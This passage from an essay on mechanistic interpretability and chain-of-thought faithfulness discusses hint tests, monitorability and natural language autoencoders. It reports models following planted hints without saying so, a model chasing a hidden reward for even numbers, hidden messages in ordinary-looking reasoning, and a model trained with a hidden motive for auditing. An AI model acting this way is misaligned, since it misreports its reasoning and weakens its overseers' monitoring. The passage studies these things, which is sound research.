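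Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the phrases identify the activity, not that they explain what it does. "A wolf in a snowy forest" might be enough to reconstruct a wolf classifier's activity whether the classifier relied on the wolf or on the snow. They raise a similar doubt about phrases suggesting that a model has recognised a test. The researchers showed that the underlying state differs between tests and ordinary use, but the difference might only reflect the tests' artificial wording. Their argument seems right, and it means the phrases, like relevance maps, are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them.

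### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can support an explanation without ruling out others. Suppose that units A and B carry the same information and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that contains only A or only B reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Deleting just one of them has no effect, so someone who tests one unit at a time might conclude that neither matters.

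In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that many circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. A circuit with a score like 0.96 is therefore enough to produce most of the behaviour, but other circuits might produce it too.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network must have one correct breakdown into parts. The number and breadth of the features researchers extract from a network depend on the settings they choose. Many treat this as a flaw in the method. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither has the only true account. They suggest judging a breakdown by how well it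 helps researchers predict and control the network.

Other researchers had suggested, for example, that language models add with waves of different frequencies, much like the modular addition network, while Nikankin and colleagues consider this only part of the mechanism. These two accounts overlap, because a unit that responds to every number ending in 5 follows a wave that repeats every ten numbers. But not all disagreements are like this. If one circuit gets to Austin through Texas and another has memorised the sentence, changing the network's representation of Texas should affect them differently, and researchers need to know how much each contributes.

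Williams and colleagues also think it is a mistake to treat studying mechanisms and studying behaviour as opposed approaches, though Grzankowski's case for looking inside networks might suggest that they are. Patterns of error can show researchers which mechanism to look for, and most tests of a mechanism end by checking the model's behaviour.

### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to ask what a language model understands. They start from the view, common among philosophers, that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding.

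**Conceptual understanding** means having one internal feature that connects many appearances of the same thing. In Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses were only to that bridge. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude said it was the bridge.

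**State-of-the-world understanding** means connecting features in ways that match the facts, and sometimes keeping track of facts as they change. The link between Dallas and Texas is a simple case. Othello-GPT tracks a changing board. When researchers trained it without any games that began with one particular opening move, about a quarter of all possible games, it still predicted legal moves in those games. But it seemed to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were enough by then.

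**Principled understanding** means having a compact circuit that captures the rule behind a whole set of facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the modular addition network. They think it meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, because it replaced thousands of memorised sums with a general method that also works on new ones.

A pocket calculator also has a compact circuit that covers all its sums. The network learned its circuit, which would matter on Grzankowski's view, but it can't count anything or detect a wrong sum. It seems safer to say that the network has one important part of understanding.

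The three kinds don't distinguish good strategies from shortcuts either, since a classifier could have a neat circuit for "snow means wolf". We know the rotation circuit is right for modular addition because we know the mathematics of the task.

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish applying a principle learned in training from discovering a new one during use. They write that discovery tends to be harder for language models, and cite the original ARC puzzles as the main test of it. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this is now much less true.

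Their larger worry is that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and all work at once. Jack Merullo and colleagues found some evidence for this by separating weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only to a few. Removing the more specialised weights made a model worse at reciting memorised text and answering factual questions from memory, but left most of its logical reasoning intact.

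A flawed mechanism can also override a sound one. In another study, researchers found a circuit that correctly detected whether a conclusion followed from its premises. But other parts of the model responded to whether the statements were plausible, and could override this circuit. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument that began with an absurd premise, such as "All apples are vegetations." Finding the circuit shows that the model has some competence in logic, but not that the model will use that competence.

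### Whether partial rules amount to competence

A system that adds by combining dozens of rough rules might seem to be right by coincidence, like the cow detector that looks for grass. Nikankin and colleagues contrast such rules with robust algorithms, and Beckmann and Queloz doubt that the rules deserve as much trust. People use rough rules too, but they can notice when a rule fails and look for a more general one. A model with many unconnected rules may have nothing that makes them agree on an unfamiliar sum.

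But the rules are much more closely connected to addition than grass is to cows. The last digit of a sum of whole numbers depends only on the last digits of the numbers added, whatever examples were in the training data. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so a correct last digit and an estimate that is off by less than 5 always identify the answer. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 leave only 95. A person who deliberately added this way would be using a valid method, even if schools don't teach it.

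Memorised parts don't disqualify the method either. A child who adds by carrying the 1 has also memorised the sum of every pair of digits, such as 6 + 9 = 15. The method gets its answer by combining weak signals, but this isn't a fault, since the modular addition network does the same with its five frequencies. Rejecting partial rules just because people add differently would be the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf criticise.

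The better objection is that a model with good rules for small numbers might have none for larger ones. Carrying works on numbers of any length, but a neuron that favours answers between 150 and 180 is useless for a sum in the millions. Nikankin and colleagues tested Llama3-8B on numbers up to 1,000. If the task is to add numbers in that range, the model's correct answers aren't coincidental, because its rules track real properties of addition and would work on most other sums in the range. But those answers are weak evidence that it can add in general.

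Partial rules could also leave gaps within the range. If few neurons covered answers between 610 and 640, for example, the model might make more mistakes there. A test on randomly chosen sums could easily miss such a gap, but a researcher who had mapped the neurons would know which sums to test.

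## What models say about their own reasoning

Researchers can also try to learn how a language model reached an answer by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that current models usually write out before answering. Reading it is much easier than tracing a circuit, but it may not describe how the model reached the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers quite differently.

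Written reasoning is faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody has a complete record of that process, so researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Hints in the question

The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it.
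3. If the answer switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the reasoning behind the new answer acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers changed by a hint in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023, they added biases to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the bias while giving reasons that never mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers used six kinds of hint to test two models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

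Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. They also depended heavily on the judging method. In one method, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other method first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

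| Hint | Influenced answers | Rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate, phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

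The gap for the professor hint is probably the most informative. The models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without presenting him as the reason for their answer. A model that writes "the professor says B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B has disclosed the hint without disclosing that it influenced the answer.

Some answers may also have switched by accident. Young's sixth hint added no text and only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, yet 186 answers switched to it. If about as many switches in each of the other groups were also accidental, excluding them would raise Claude Sonnet 4's rate for the "you chose this before" hint from 35.5% to about 50%. The rate for the last hint would rise only to about 84%.

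DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, but these results don't show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed.

People who see only a model's final answer are much less likely to learn that it was given a hint than people who also see its reasoning. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young reads this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to select one option, and a short reply to that instruction leaves out nearly all of the reasoning.

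### What the hint test misses

The standard hints point to wrong answers, but a hint that points to the right answer is closer to the Clever Hans problem. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles with both kinds of hint. It acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern is common, written reasoning is least likely to reveal an outside influence when the answer is correct.

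Models' stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for signs of this on standard questions, such as a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions and justifying it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

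Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues cut written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended on the missing or altered steps. But how much the reasoning mattered varied a lot by task.

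### When a task can't be done without writing

A model can use a hint in a multiple-choice question without reasoning, simply by copying the letter. Written reasoning may be more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer. METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning may be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful" by the usual tests.

A transformer can do only a limited number of steps in a row for each token. It can do a short calculation inside the network, but for a long one it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If a model multiplies two large numbers this way, the partial products in its text are part of the calculation.

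Researchers can test whether a model needs written reasoning by asking it to answer immediately. If it solves 90% of a set of problems with written reasoning but only 10% without, most of its successes depend on the text. If it solves 85% without, the text could have played no part in nearly all of its correct answers.

This is a good reason not to apply the 25% rate from the hint test to long mathematical problems. But written reasoning can mislead even when a model needs it to reach an answer. Roger and Greenblatt showed that models can hide information in reasoning that reads like ordinary English. A model could also need to write out its algebra but still steer it towards an answer it took from a hint.

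Newer models need less written reasoning to complete tasks. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists the need for written reasoning as the first of five conditions for using it to monitor a model. The paper quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra can do a "greatly expanded" set of tasks without written reasoning, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it describes the model's reasoning as legible and informative. The developers rely mostly on private tests, so outsiders can't easily compare these models with each other or with Young's twelve models.

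### Putting internal states into words

Natural language autoencoders, which helped to explain why Claude sometimes replied in Russian, describe a model's internal states whether or not the model has written anything about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, scored each one by how well the second copy of the model could rebuild a state from the first copy's description. If h is the original state, which is a long list of numbers, and ĥ is the rebuilt one, the score is

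1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean state).

The 60% to 80% that the autoencoders captured is a score of about 0.6 to 0.8, where always guessing the mean state would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

This score doesn't reward readable English, and in some early runs it rose while the descriptions turned into garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at given points in a text, and first trained both copies on these summaries. They then penalised descriptions that strayed too far from what this first training had produced. The descriptions sound like reports of thoughts partly because Claude's summaries did.

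The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the descriptions were related to Claude's behaviour. They rebuilt one state from the original description and another from the edited one, then added the difference between them to Claude's own state. Editing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme about half the time, but the edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description so that it penalised even numbers instead of rewarding them. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change of state. The behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with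 the public version of the model.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits show a causal link, but not that the descriptions are right about what the states do. A description might read, "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." If the first half is enough to rebuild the state, the second half could be false without lowering the score. In the experiment with even numbers, the edit may have worked much like an extra instruction, so it doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards.

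Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that losing a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about what the model was doing with that text, which nobody could check.

Two later studies support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) used the second copy as a judge. The judge preferred the right description to descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It preferred the right description to a version with one claim made false in only 60.2% of 35 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from guessing given the standard error of 6.7 points. However, the test treated the original descriptions as true, and they often contain mistakes. If the original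 claim was already false, there was no right answer.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) applied a version of the hint test to a small model, Qwen3-8B. They showed it 30 questions with a black square beside the right answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again to see whether the square had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell whether it had from the autoencoder's description of Qwen's state. The judge's accuracy improved early in the autoencoder's training but not after that, and several improvements to the method didn't help.

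Other descriptions were more useful. With almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen identified when a book was written, or an essay writer's native language, more accurately from descriptions of its own states than from the text itself. The autoencoder could bring out information that was in Qwen's states but not in its answers. To expose a shortcut, though, researchers need to know what the model would have done without the cue, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a model's states may contain little information about that.

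### The developers' safeguards

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces its method as one that "does speak for itself", but its practical advice is more cautious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text. For a passage about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the passage doesn't mention, but it would probably be right about the dynasty.

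A tool that usually fails can still help investigators choose what to examine, if someone checks its suggestions. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in under 3% without one.

Šekrst and Geld's complaint is that independent checks are hardest to find where people most want to use the tool, such as when they suspect a released model of deceiving them. Repetition isn't much of a substitute, because the same autoencoder could make the same mistake about several neighbouring states. They would add three requirements:

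- Developers should test a sample of the claims by changing the state and seeing whether the model behaves as the description predicts.
- They should separate the words that identify a state from those that say what it does, and mark the latter as hypotheses until someone has tested them.
- They should publish the error rate for claims that anyone can check, as a minimum estimate for those that nobody can, and demand more evidence when a mistake would be costly.

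The first requirement matters most, since it would have exposed the false half of the "sorry" description.

### When a self-report counts as evidence

A system can give a wrong account of its own reasoning and still be intelligent. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers then secretly swapped the photographs. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

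A model's account of its reasoning can also be correct by coincidence. If Claude had added by carrying the 1, its description would have been true, but it would presumably have given the same description whatever method it used, because that is how people explain addition. A correct report is evidence that a model can report on its own processing only if the report changes when the process does. Researchers could test this by changing how a model reaches its answer, as they did when they replaced Texas with California, and then asking how it got there. If its account changed to match, that would be evidence of self-monitoring, which matters to anyone who agrees with Ryle that intelligent performers notice what they are doing wrong.

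A model's explanation of its reasoning is most useful before researchers have other evidence of how it reached its answer, because it gives them a specific claim to test. For example, if a model writes that it followed a professor's opinion given in the prompt, researchers can remove the professor and see whether the answer changes. Once other evidence has shown how the model reached its answer, an explanation that matches adds little to the case that the strategy is valid.

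Without other support, a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, especially that a factor it leaves out had no influence. Suppose 30% of a model's answers depend on a hint, and the model never mentions a hint that had no effect. If it acknowledges real influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, then an answer that doesn't mention the hint still has a 24% chance of depending on it. If the model acknowledged them 90% of the time, close to the best rate in Young's test, that chance would be about 4%. But those rates come from hints that researchers planted, and nobody knows how often models acknowledge shortcuts that no one has thought of.

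Written reasoning can still be good evidence if readers check it instead of trusting it as an account of how the model reached its answer. If a model writes a proof of a new theorem, a mathematician can check it line by line. A valid proof supports the theorem no matter how the model found it, and a model that can produce such proofs for many unfamiliar problems is unlikely to be right by coincidence.
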